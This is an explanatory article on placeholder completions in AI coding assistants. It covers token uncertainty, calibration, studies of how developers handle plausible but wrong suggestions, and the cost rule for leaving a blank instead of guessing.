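# Placeholders instead of guesses in AI code completion, and when they save developers effort

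## What a placeholder completion is

Code completion is a feature of programming editors that suggests the next piece of code as a developer types. Older versions list names that fit at the cursor. Newer ones, such as GitHub Copilot, suggest whole lines or blocks using a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text and code to continue a passage. A placeholder completion is a suggestion of this newer kind in which the model writes the part it can predict and leaves a visible marker, the placeholder, where a person must supply the rest. Some papers call the marker a hole.

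A developer is writing the checkout code for an online shop and wants the line `discount = 0.85`, so that members pay 85% of the normal price. Someone chose the figure in a meeting, and it appears nowhere in the project's files. The assistant can respond in three ways.

| Response | What appears in the editor | What is left for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong guess | `discount = 0.90` | Notice that the figure is wrong, go to it, delete it, type the right one |
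| Placeholder | `discount = [blank]` | Go to the blank and type the figure |
| No suggestion | nothing | Type the whole line |

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a similar example in *From Guessing to Placeholding*. The Tencent team trained models to write finished code in some places and leave blanks in others, a method they call Adaptive Placeholder Completion (APC). They use "hard completion" for a suggestion with every detail filled in; "concrete completion" is a plainer name.

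The outcome in the table's empty row is common. According to *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), a paper on the completion service of the editor maker JetBrains, the service displays only about a third of the completions that still fit the code when they are ready, and developers accept about 30% of the ones it displays.

### From keystroke to grey text

An editor does not call the model at every keystroke. Microsoft publishes the code that handles suggestions in its editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code), and VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025) lists the steps. The software first checks whether the developer is typing out the previous suggestion, which can then stay on screen. If not, it looks for a stored suggestion it can reuse, and then for a request from the last keystroke that is still running. If all three checks fail, it assembles a prompt from the current file,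 other open files and the wider workspace, and sends the prompt to the model. It then adjusts the raw output to fit the file's indentation and syntax, and uses confidence and context to decide whether to show one line or several.

The result appears at the cursor as dimmed text, often called ghost text. In VS Code, Tab accepts it, Escape dismisses it, and another shortcut accepts only the next word. With that shortcut, a developer can already get the effect of a placeholder by accepting only `discount =` and typing the figure. This works because the doubtful part comes last. If it is in the middle of a suggestion, a developer who stops there loses the good code that follows.

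All this has to keep up with someone typing, which limits the size of the model. *Mellum* (2025) describes the Mellum models, which JetBrains built for its own editors and which have 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Their developers argue that a compact model like this can meet the cost and speed limits of interactive use. The training includes "fill-in-the-middle", in which the model sees the code before and after a gap and learns to write what goes between.

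### Why the model fills in what it cannot know

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a symbol. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually the most likely or close to it, adds it to the text and repeats. This loop has no step for leaving something out, so every position gets something concrete unless training has made the model likely to produce a token that stands for a blank.

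In the files a model learns from, a value nearly always follows `discount =`, so the model learns that a number is likely there and roughly which numbers are common, but it cannot learn this shop's number. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain the difference mathematically in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Patterns that recur throughout the training data, such as grammar and spelling, produce few errors, while facts without repeated support produce errors that the model cannot avoid, even if the data contain no mistakes. In a simplified setting, they show that the rate of invented answers is at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the data. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a model that has had only this first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They compare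 this to autocomplete, which should spell everything correctly in a sentence about when somebody was born but may still make up the date.

Code also mixes regularities and one-offs, often within one line. The variable name, the equals sign and the indentation are regularities. The figure 0.85 is a one-off, and it is harder to predict than the birthdays because it was never in the training data.

Later stages of training could teach a model to hold back, but Kalai and his co-authors argue that common ways of scoring models encourage guessing, because admitting ignorance scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess might be right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, lists SWE-bench, a well-known test in which a model repairs real software, among the benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining.

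### Top probability, entropy and calibration

Placing blanks correctly requires a measure of how certain the model is at each point in the code. The simplest is the top probability, which is the probability the model gives to its most likely next token. Another is entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over all the candidates. The formula is H = −Σ p ln p, the negative sum of each token's probability times its natural logarithm, and the unit is the nat.

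Suppose that after `discount` the model gives 0.98 to the equals sign and 0.02 to some other symbol. After the equals sign it gives 0.4 to `0.90`, 0.3 to `0.80`, 0.2 to `0.85` and 0.1 to `0.95`. (Real models often split a number into several tokens; treating it as one keeps the sum short.) Then:

- Equals sign: H = −(0.98 ln 0.98 + 0.02 ln 0.02) ≈ 0.10 nats
- Figure: H = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.28 nats

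Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and greatest when every candidate is equally likely. With four candidates, the maximum is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, so the model in this example has almost no preference among the four figures.

Entropy usually falls as top probability rises, but it also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. A model that splits its probability evenly between two tokens has a top probability of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69 nats. If it gives 0.5 to one token and spreads the other half evenly over fifty others, the top probability is still 0.5, but the entropy is 2.65 nats. By the model's own estimate, its top choice is equally likely to be right in both cases, but the second case has more alternatives.

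That estimate is only useful if it is related to how often the model is right, and a model is calibrated when the two match. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, explain this with a weather forecast, where it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) states that a calibrated code model's predictions with confidence p are correct with frequency p, for every value of p. If such a model gives its first choice 0.4, as with `0.90` above, it will be right in 40% of such cases.

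It will still be wrong the other 60% of the time, so calibration is different from accuracy. Calibration is also not enough to locate an error. A forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Gros and Devanbu warn that a model that behaves like this can get a near-perfect score on one common measure of calibration.

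The evidence on model calibration in Kalai and colleagues' 2025 version comes from an older model, GPT-4, from 2023. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after its first stage of training and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred outputs. Answering multiple-choice questions is different from writing code, however. Zhu and colleagues report that completion models often supply wrong details with high certainty. If so, a high top probability is poor protection against a bad guess.

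### Where the missing answer is

A model can be uncertain about a piece of code because the answer is in the developer's head. The discount is one example. Another, also from Zhu and colleagues, concerns a web application in which a developer needs to attach an address to a function. A concrete completion supplied `/start_approval` as the address and `POST` as the type of request. The version with placeholders keeps the structure and leaves both details open:

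```python
@approval_bp.route('/[blank]', methods=['[blank]'])
def get_applications():
```

A larger model would not help much here, because several addresses are equally reasonable and the developer has not yet written one down. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the situation itself, so improving the model would not remove it.

In other cases the answer already exists, in a library or elsewhere in the project, but the model has not learned it or does not have it in its context. A function may take its arguments in an order that a stronger model would predict correctly. A company may have an internal payment library that no public model was trained on. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and more training or more context can reduce it.

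Such gaps are common in professional work. *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 100 popular Java and Python projects in which more than 70% of functions depended on other code. In the paper's own study, six models each wrote ten versions of each of 230 Python functions from real projects, and annotators sorted the faults. Some faults conflicted with facts about libraries and programming interfaces. Others conflicted with the project itself, such as calls to methods that did not exist or mistakes about configuration files. When the researchers searched the project for similar code and added the best match to the prompt, all six models improved. The models were small or old by current standards (GPT-3.5-Turbo was one), so their error rates are a poor guide to today's assistants, though the kinds of error are still recognisable.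 The most frequent fault for every model was failing to meet the requirements of the task. That often results from misunderstanding the task rather than lacking a detail, so a placeholder would not obviously help.

If the right function name is in a file the assistant did not read, reading the file is better than asking the developer to type the name. Searching is wasted effort if only the developer knows the answer. But the assistant may be unable to tell which case it faces. The shop's discount, for example, might be in a settings file the assistant hasn't opened, or it might not be written down anywhere, and the prompt would look much the same either way.

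### What each response costs

Zhu and colleagues break the developer's effort into four parts: identifying a wrong guess, deleting it, navigating to it, and, when there is a placeholder instead, filling in the code by hand. This separation is a little too clean, because a developer who deletes a wrong guess must also type the right code, and a developer with a placeholder must still move the cursor to it. It is more realistic to compare two totals. The correction effort covers noticing a wrong guess, moving to it, deleting it and typing the replacement. The fill effort covers moving to the placeholder, deciding what belongs there and typing it.

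In the running example, correcting the wrong guess and filling the placeholder each take five keystrokes. With the guess, the developer presses Tab to accept, deletes two digits and types two new ones. With the placeholder, the developer presses Tab and types `0.85`, assuming that the editor puts the cursor straight into the blank. Typing the whole line takes fifteen keystrokes. Had the assistant guessed `0.86`, correcting it would have taken fewer keystrokes than filling the placeholder. A wrong guess that is quicker to edit than to replace is a near miss. Zhu and colleagues assume that filling a placeholder takes less effort than correcting a wrong guess, but they accept that this may not hold for near misses.

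Counting keystrokes leaves out the work of identifying the error. `0.90` looks as finished as `0.85`, and the program runs with either. If the developer does not check, the shop charges members the wrong price without any error message, whereas a blank is hard to overlook. The effort of correcting the error depends on the code. A wrong call with four arguments takes longer to delete than two digits, and a mistake in the middle of a block takes longer to reach than one at the end of a line. How often the guess would have been right also matters, since a correct concrete completion needs no repair.

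### Placeholders before language models

Code editors left placeholders for programmers to fill in long before they could predict code. Teitelbaum and Reps (1981) built the Cornell Program Synthesizer for teaching and writing programs. It was a structure editor, which means it worked with the grammatical units of a language instead of individual characters. According to LaToza's (2017) summary, *The Cornell Program Synthesizer*, a command inserted a template with all the necessary keywords and left placeholders for text of the correct type, such as a statement. Mainstream editors later adopted a looser form of code templates.

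*Principled Syntactic Code Completion using Placeholders* (de Souza Amorim, Erdweg and colleagues, 2016) describes a weakness in the looser form. The editor Eclipse had a template for creating an object that filled its gaps with the dummy words `type` and `name`. If a developer left completion mode too early, those words stayed in the program and passed for real code. The paper proposes adding explicit placeholders to the grammar itself, one for each kind of construct, so that the software can recognise an assignment with no value yet as an incomplete program. Placeholders from a language model also need to be distinguishable from real code, because otherwise they amount to wrong guesses.

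In both systems, the grammar or the template's writer determined where the gaps went. APC is "adaptive" because the model places gaps according to context. It may write `discount = 1.0` in full where the context makes the value clear, and leave a gap two lines earlier.

Program sketching, described by Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, reverses the roles. The programmer writes a partial program and a separate specification of what it should do, and a synthesizer fills in the missing pieces so that the program meets the specification. This suits details that follow from a stated goal, but it could not produce the shop's discount unless the specification already determined it.

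Language models also use gaps that they fill in themselves before a suggestion reaches the editor. In some systems, a model first outlines the code and then fills in the details, and fill-in-the-middle training marks the place where the model must write. These gaps can look identical to placeholders, but the developer who wanted 0.85 still receives a finished line with a different number in it.

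## How developers respond to plausible but wrong suggestions

A developer who sees `discount = 0.90` in grey text might press Tab and then correct the number, or ignore the suggestion and type nearly the same line by hand. A developer who presses Tab without reading the number might leave the error in the program, and someone might later spend an afternoon finding out why the checkout totals are off. These responses take very different amounts of effort, and a placeholder would help with some more than others.

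Studies of how developers respond to plausible but wrong suggestions draw on usage logs, surveys, screen recordings and experiments. Most of the recent work covers long passages of code from chatbots and coding agents, which edit files and run commands for a developer. The evidence on short completions at the cursor, where a placeholder fits most naturally, is mostly older or comes from companies' own logs.

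### What 3 million logged interactions show

Zhu and colleagues analysed the largest dataset, over 3 million logged interactions with code completion from Tencent. In nearly 61% of them, the developer either accepted the suggestion and then edited it, or rejected it and then wrote code that was more than 80% similar to it. The team concluded that models often go wrong at a few particular tokens, so they tried placeholders.

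The running example could fall into either group, depending on whether the developer pressed Tab. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhu and colleagues measure the similarity of two strings as twice the number of characters they share in order, divided by their combined length. `discount = 0.90` and `discount = 0.85` are each 15 characters long and share 13, so their similarity is 26/30, or about 0.87. A developer who rejects the first and types the second has turned down a line 87% similar to the one they wanted, but the shop's customers would notice the wrong discount.

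The 61% is hard to interpret because the paper does not separate edits after acceptance from rejections. If Tencent's developers accept 30% of suggestions, like JetBrains's users, edits after acceptance could account for at most 30 percentage points, and rejections for at least 31. Developers who rejected a suggestion had nothing to delete, since ghost text disappears when they type something else. They lost the time spent reading it and the chance to skip some typing. A placeholder would save them effort only if they accepted it.

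A correct suggestion can also fall into either group. "More than 80% similar" includes 100%, so if a fast typist ignores a correct suggestion and types the same line, that would seem to count as a rejection of the second kind. In the first group, the developer may have renamed a variable or had a better idea. The similarity threshold also seems to apply only to rejections, in which case changing two digits of an accepted suggestion counts the same as rewriting all of it. Acceptance also depends on more than correctness. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) lists personal coding habits and the project among the factors that separate accepted suggestions from rejected ones.

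To learn why developers made these changes, a researcher would need to know which tokens changed and how soon, and ideally what similar developers did when given the same line with a blank in it. The count supports only a weaker claim, that developers often end up with code close to the suggestion but not identical to it. Zhu and colleagues also say that checking and correcting a wrong suggestion often takes more mental effort than typing the code from scratch. Edit logs do not record mental effort, so evidence for this has to come from studies of people at work.

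### Accepting first and checking later

Accepting a completion takes one keystroke, so acceptance is weak evidence that the developer has read it. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) had 21 programmers review their own GitHub Copilot sessions and label what they had been doing at each point. The label for putting off thought about a suggestion appeared 61 times. Some programmers accepted a suggestion to see it with the editor's normal code colouring, and others to see what Copilot would suggest next.

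The programmers accepted about 34% of suggestions on average, but only about 7% of those that appeared while they were editing code they had already written. A rejection may therefore be due more to bad timing than to bad code, which is another reason to be cautious about the Tencent figure.

Checking suggestions later also takes time. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites the same research as finding that developers using Copilot spent about 38% of their time thinking about or verifying suggestions, debugging and testing, and editing written code. Wrong suggestions account for only part of that time, because programmers without an assistant also debug and edit.

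Developers later discard much of the AI code they accept. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study by Sabouri and colleagues in which developers ultimately kept only 52% of AI suggestions. As with the Tencent logs, the percentage alone does not show how many discarded suggestions were wrong and how many were just no longer needed.

Developers can reasonably put off checking a suggestion when something will force them to return to it. If Copilot invents a function name, the program usually stops with an error when it reaches that line. A guessed value such as `0.90` usually causes no error, so a developer who plans to check it later has to remember to do so, possibly after writing another fifty lines.

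### How much developers read

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct recent figures on how carefully developers read AI-generated code. The survey covered 116 people in Bangladesh. About three quarters were software engineers, and most used AI assistants several times a day. Only 25.0% said they read every line thoroughly before running the code. Another 44.8% said they read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% said they skimmed it or ran it immediately.

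The most common check was to run the code and look at the output, which 73.3% of respondents did. Only 26.7% used unit tests, which are small automated checks on one piece of a program. Neither method is likely to catch an error in the shop's discount unless someone already knows the right figure. The output would be a believable price, and a developer who thought the discount was 10% would write a test that checked for 10%.

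All but one of the 116 respondents (99.1%) had at some time accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Anyone who uses an assistant every day for a year has many chances to accept one bug, and most programmers have also accepted one in a colleague's code, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. It does not show how often this happens per suggestion, or whether the bug came from a missing detail or faulty logic.

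Respondents who said they read more carefully were less likely to accept code because it "looks right" (a rank correlation of −0.68, where −1 means exactly opposite rankings). They also reported accepting buggy code less often (−0.53). But respondents rated both their own care and their own results, so general conscientiousness could explain part of the pattern, as Latif and colleagues acknowledge. Careful readers may also notice more of the bugs they have accepted, which would make the true relationship stronger than the reported one.

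Respondents with at least eight years of programming experience were much more likely to read every line thoroughly. Of those with 8 to 15 years, 50.0% did so, as did 53.3% of those with more, compared with between 9.7% and 12.9% of each less experienced group. By these percentages, 21 of the survey's 29 thorough readers had at least eight years' experience.

Experienced developers also reported careful reading in a trial by the independent evaluator METR. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, 75% of whom said they read every line of AI-generated code. Their projects had strict review standards, so reviewers would have sent careless work back. If placeholders mainly protect people from errors they would not otherwise notice,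 such developers have less to gain from them than the average respondent in Bangladesh, though they might still save some effort on repairs.

All of these figures depend on developers describing themselves accurately. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, came closer to observing behaviour. They gave 76 people, most of them recruited from university courses, 25 minutes for a programming task that used either Python and GitHub's API or Java and a database. Sixty-two could use any AI assistant, and 14 could not use one. Afterwards, each person watched a recording of their screen, divided it into intervals and labelled what they had been doing in each.

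The share of intervals spent on reading and comprehension was about 15 percentage points lower in the AI group, and the share spent running code was about 10 points higher. For example, people working on the Python task often pasted in generated code, ran it, and moved on if it seemed to work. However, the researchers did not assign people to the groups at random. People in the group without AI had rarely or never used it for programming, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

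Independently of that comparison, the study found that 32 of the 62 people with AI finished every part of their task, but only 10 got every part right. None of the 14 people without AI finished. The researchers had chosen tasks with clear outputs so that participants could see at once whether their code was correct. Some of the mistakes may have had nothing to do with the AI, but people who rely on running the code can still reach the end of a task without noticing that part of it is wrong.

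### Experiments on missed errors

Researchers who know where the errors in a program are can count how many of them people find. Tang and colleagues used Copilot to generate faulty code for three Java programs and gave it to 28 people, 24 of them students. The researchers allowed 20 minutes for each program and told only half of the participants that Copilot had written the code.

Some of the bugs resembled the discount example. In a program for managing a zoo, Copilot's code for creating a lion gave it feathers in one line and set the wrong default for its conservation status in another. The instructions gave the right default, so a careful reader could have found that second mistake.

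Participants who knew the code came from Copilot fixed 57.7% of the bugs on average, and those who did not know fixed 44.6%. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042), and the sample was small. The informed participants also searched more and reported a higher mental workload. Developers using code completion know that a model wrote the suggestion, so the informed group is the better comparison. The researchers had asked participants to check and repair the code, whereas developers in everyday work aren't told that there is a bug to find. Even so, the informed group left over 40% of the bugs unfixed.

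A later eye-tracking study makes it less clear that a label leads to better checking. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) had 32 practitioners from 20 organisations review four Python files. Humans had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw it without one. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from what reviewers believed about the code.

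Reviewers spent longer on passages with the label. They spent about 5 seconds (33%) longer on a 6-line passage and about 15 seconds (60%) longer on a more complex 25-line passage. But the jumps their eyes made from one point to the next stayed the same length. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming, so the reviewers seem to have looked for longer without reading more closely, although many had said in interviews that they were more thorough with AI code.

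Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files to make the review realistic but did not score how many the reviewers found, so the extra seconds may have helped or been wasted. They cite earlier research in which people who looked at faulty code longer found more bugs, which would fit with the result from Tang and colleagues. For placeholders, the more important limitation is that a label covers a whole passage, so it warns the reader that something may be wrong without showing where, whereas a blank marks the exact position. Highlighting the doubtful tokens, which researchers have also tested, falls in between.

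Reading a suggestion closely is sometimes not enough to judge it. In an experiment in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), participants tried to pick the correct program out of five AI suggestions. Some used TiCoder, a tool that shows possible tests for the code and asks the user whether they are right. They were more likely to identify the correct program than people without the tool, though the difference was statistically significant for only one of its two versions. Two participants wrote their own tests and still could not find one that exposed the bug. However, a TiCoder user who misjudged a test might never see a correct program again.

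### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias and anchoring could make wrong suggestions more harmful. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, and anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. If either is strong, a wrong value wastes keystrokes and also makes the developer less likely to arrive at the right one.

Two studies include clear individual cases of automation bias. One respondent in the survey by Latif and colleagues merged a change after only skimming it, because the model's explanation was so confident and listed the edge cases the code supposedly handled. In the study by Wu and colleagues, a participant whose AI-generated code failed spent three minutes checking whether the laptop was broken. Another assumed that any wrong output came from a bad prompt. These examples involve chatbots and agents, which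 can produce explanations that make their code more persuasive. Ghost text comes without an explanation, although a finished line of code can look authoritative by itself.

There is less evidence on anchoring, which matters for the theory behind APC. Zhu and colleagues cite the anchoring effect to support their assumption that filling a blank takes less effort than correcting an error, but they do not measure the effect. *Grounded Copilot* (Barke and colleagues, 2022) reported anchoring, in which the first information programmers received influenced what they did next, but those programmers were looking through several Copilot suggestions side by side rather than seeing a single suggestion at the cursor.

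The same programmers treated repetition as a sign of confidence, so they were more inclined to believe a pattern that appeared in several suggestions. This makes sense for the regular parts of code, such as the order of steps for opening a file. But it would mislead them about the discount, because a model that gives `0.90` a high probability will repeat it across suggestions.

In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) report an online experiment in which 173 programmers saw AI-written JavaScript solutions either with or without explanatory comments. The participants then solved a programming problem without AI, and the researchers measured how similar their code was to the AI's. The comments affected how much of the AI's code people adopted, regardless of their expertise. Comments don't change how a program runs, so the presentation of the code influenced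 how people used it. But the similarity scores don't show whether participants also copied any mistakes in the AI's code.

None of these experiments compared developers who saw a line with a wrong value to developers who saw the same line with a blank. A developer who only half remembers the discount might plausibly accept `0.90` but look the figure up if the line had a blank. This is an inference from related findings.

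### Repairing, rewriting and debugging

When developers notice an error, the work needed to fix it depends mostly on how far it has spread. In the Java experiment by Tang and colleagues, some of the generated code had so many faults that participants deleted or disabled almost all of it and wrote their own. After a long struggle with the first task, one participant said they might delete everything at the start next time.

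That participant had spent the time trying to understand code that was not worth understanding. On the same task, Copilot had written the numbers from the sample output directly into the program instead of calculating them, and several other participants looked for a special meaning in them. Readers search for a reason behind an odd value because a person who leaves one in a program often has a reason, but there may be none when a model generated it. Khojah and colleagues heard a similar view from a game developer, who would give a coworker the benefit of the doubt over strangely complex code but was immediately suspicious of such code from an AI.

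A placeholder could have prevented some of this confusion by replacing a misleading value. But where the suggested code solved the wrong problem, a placeholder would only have made it look more carefully thought out than it was.

Debugging takes longest when the developer does not know the code. Latif and colleagues also watched 14 developers spend 45 to 60 minutes building a small web application with their own AI tools, and partway through asked each to explain, fix or change a part of it. Those who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file. Three others could not find the part. One had stopped the AI mid-run because its reasoning was going wrong, but then could not find a small bug in the finished code. Two developers who had typed almost nothing were as quick as those who had written everything, because their teams' instructions had made the AI follow a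 structure they already knew.

Cost can also lead people to accept code they doubt. One of the 14 kept questionable output because he had already paid for the tokens, and planned to fix any bugs later. This applies mainly to agents that charge by usage. Developers lose very little when they reject an inline completion, so they are less tempted to keep a bad one.

### Effects on total working time

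An assistant would slow developers down overall if checking and repairing its suggestions took more time than the good ones saved. In the METR trial in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The trial's 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether to allow AI. When it was allowed, developers mostly used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old.

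The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys in this field, since people who misjudge whether a tool saves them time may also misjudge how carefully they check its output.

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's generations, excluding three developers who used their own Cursor accounts. All the developers said they had to modify AI-generated code, and 56% said they often made major changes. One lost at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing all the changes and doing the work by hand.

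Even so, in the 44 tasks with usable screen recordings, developers spent only about 9% of their working time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output when AI was allowed. Eliminating all of that work would have recovered roughly half of the slowdown. On a 119-minute task, it would have saved about 11 of the 19 minutes lost. Placeholders would eliminate much less, because most of the review concerned code that developers would have had to read anyway.

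The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Original developers who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
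| New recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero, and METR considers the data very weak evidence for the size of any improvement. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI on half their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for this reason, so the experiment probably missed the work where AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026.

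Self-reported gains are far larger. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent estimated that AI had tripled their speed. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of the value AI added to their work than any other group it studied, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed.

None of these totals can isolate the time lost to a wrong value in a short completion. The developers used chat and agents as well as completion, and an assistant could make them much faster overall while still wasting a few seconds each time it inserts a made-up number. Tencent's online comparison of placeholders with ordinary completions addresses that smaller loss more directly.

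### When a wrong suggestion is still useful

Many developers do not expect a suggestion to be right. Participants interviewed by Wu and colleagues often treated AI code as a first draft. One said he would try Copilot's suggestion, keep it if it worked, and otherwise adjust it or ask ChatGPT to improve it. In the recordings, people repeatedly implemented code first and worked out the design afterwards, using the AI's version as a starting point. Developers who work this way expect to edit code after accepting it, and those edits would still be included in the 61% from the Tencent logs.

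Programmers can also learn from a faulty suggestion. Two participants in the experiment by Tang and colleagues found it helpful that Copilot made different mistakes from their own. One said that they would repeat the same mistakes when debugging their own code, while Copilot approached the problem differently. Barke and colleagues saw programmers combine pieces of several suggestions, so a suggestion could be useful even if parts of it were wrong.

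Some people already divide the work roughly as a placeholder would. A participant in Wu and colleagues' study liked to keep the main body of ChatGPT's code and write the rest himself, because that made it easier to verify. He chose which parts to keep after seeing the whole suggestion. A placeholder sets that division in advance, so the developer never sees the code the model would have written.

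Sometimes that hidden guess contains useful information. `discount = 0.90` is the wrong figure, but it shows that the value should be a number to multiply the price by. A developer who sees it is less likely to enter `15` or `0.15` for 15% off than one who sees a blank. Both values fit the name `discount`, but the first would charge members fifteen times the normal price and the second would charge them 15% of it.

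## When a blank costs less than a guess

A blank is worth leaving when filling it takes less effort than a guess would cost on average. Zhu and colleagues turn this into a rule. At each position, the assistant either writes a concrete token or leaves a placeholder, and the developer's effort takes one of three values:

- 0 if the token is right
- C_HC if the token is wrong (HC stands for "hard completion")
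- C_PC if there is a placeholder, whatever the right answer turns out to be

The assistant does not know in advance whether its token is right, so the comparison has to use averages. Suppose it always writes its most likely token, and p is the probability that this token is right. The guess is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its average cost is (1 − p) × C_HC. The placeholder costs C_PC every time. The placeholder is therefore cheaper when

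(1 − p) × C_HC > C_PC

which rearranges to

p < 1 − C_PC / C_HC.

If filling a blank takes 3 seconds and correcting a wrong guess takes 5, the threshold is 1 − 3/5 = 0.40. (These timings, like those in the worked examples below, are illustrative.) Only the ratio matters, so 3 and 5 minutes would give the same threshold.

In the running example, the assistant gave the equals sign a probability of 0.98. Guessing it takes up 0.1 seconds of the developer's time on average, while a blank would take up 3. The assistant gave `0.90` a probability of 0.4, which is exactly on the threshold, because a guess takes an average of 0.6 × 5 = 3 seconds, the same as a blank. If the assistant were slightly less confident, or errors took slightly longer to fix, a blank would save time.

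Compared with a blank, a right guess saves 3 seconds and a wrong guess loses 2. The threshold is therefore 40%: when guesses are right that often, guessing and leaving a blank take the same time on average.

For a whole suggestion, Zhu and colleagues add up the time spent at every position. They state that placeholders save time overall if and only if at least one of them is at a position where a blank takes less time than a guess. One such position is not enough, because a badly placed blank can cancel the gain from a good one. With the same timings, a blank in place of a figure with probability 0.2 saves 1 second, but a second blank in place of the equals sign wastes 2.9 seconds.

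### The same rule elsewhere

In research on classifiers, programs that sort things into categories, this threshold is called Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule for many categories. If a mistake costs 1 and declining to answer costs c, the best policy is to decline whenever the most likely category's probability is at most 1 − c. Setting c to C_PC/C_HC gives the threshold for placeholders.

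*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule does not need exact probabilities. If c is 0.2, a classifier choosing between two categories only has to determine whether a probability is above 0.8, not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. A coding assistant with a threshold of 0.40 could report 0.7 instead of 0.98 for the equals sign and still make the right decision, because its estimates need to be accurate mainly around the threshold.

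Kalai and colleagues propose the same rule for scoring language models. The model would be instructed to answer only if its confidence is above t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For t = 0.40, the penalty is two thirds of a point, the same ratio as the 2 seconds lost on a wrong guess to the 3 seconds saved on a right one.

The company behind the editor Cursor uses similar arithmetic to decide whether to show a suggestion at all. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing trains the model to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The reward they use in practice is more complicated but follows the same principle.

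A poorly calibrated model can choose wrongly between guessing and leaving a blank. If it reports 0.6 confidence for guesses that are right 30% of the time, the estimated time lost per guess will be 2 seconds when the real average is 3.5, and the model will guess where it should have left a blank.

### Why high entropy is not enough

Zhu and colleagues also express the threshold in terms of entropy, reasoning that measuring the top probability requires access to the model's internal distribution. But calculating entropy requires that access too, since it uses the probability of every candidate instead of just the highest.

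Their derivation assumes that K candidates are equally likely. Each then has a probability of 1/K, and the entropy H is ln K, so the top probability equals e^(−H). Substituting this into the rule shows that the placeholder wins when the entropy is above

H* = ln(C_HC / (C_HC − C_PC)).

If a blank takes 3 seconds to fill and a wrong guess takes 5 seconds to correct, the entropy threshold H* is ln 2.5, or about 0.92 nats. The assistant should guess when there are two equally likely candidates, which have an entropy of 0.69 nats, but leave a blank when there are three, which have an entropy of 1.10 nats.

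According to the paper's theorem, a placeholder has a strictly lower expected cost than a guess at any position where the entropy exceeds the threshold H*. The proof covers only the case where all candidates are equally likely, and the claim is false in general.

The entropy H is the average of −ln q over all the candidates, weighted by q, where q is each candidate's probability. The most likely candidate, with probability p, has the smallest −ln q, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest term. So H is at least −ln p, and p is at least e^(−H). *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (Sason and Verdú, 2017) lists an equivalent result, that the error rate of the best possible guess is at most 1 − e^(−H).

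If the top probability is below 0.40, the entropy must be above 0.92 nats. The converse is false, because the top probability can be well above e^(−H). Entropy above H* is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a placeholder to be better than a guess.

| Candidates | Top probability | Entropy (nats) | Average cost of guessing | Cost of a blank | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely | 0.50 | 0.69 | 2.5 s | 3 s | Guess |
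| Three equally likely | 0.33 | 1.10 | 3.3 s | 3 s | Blank |
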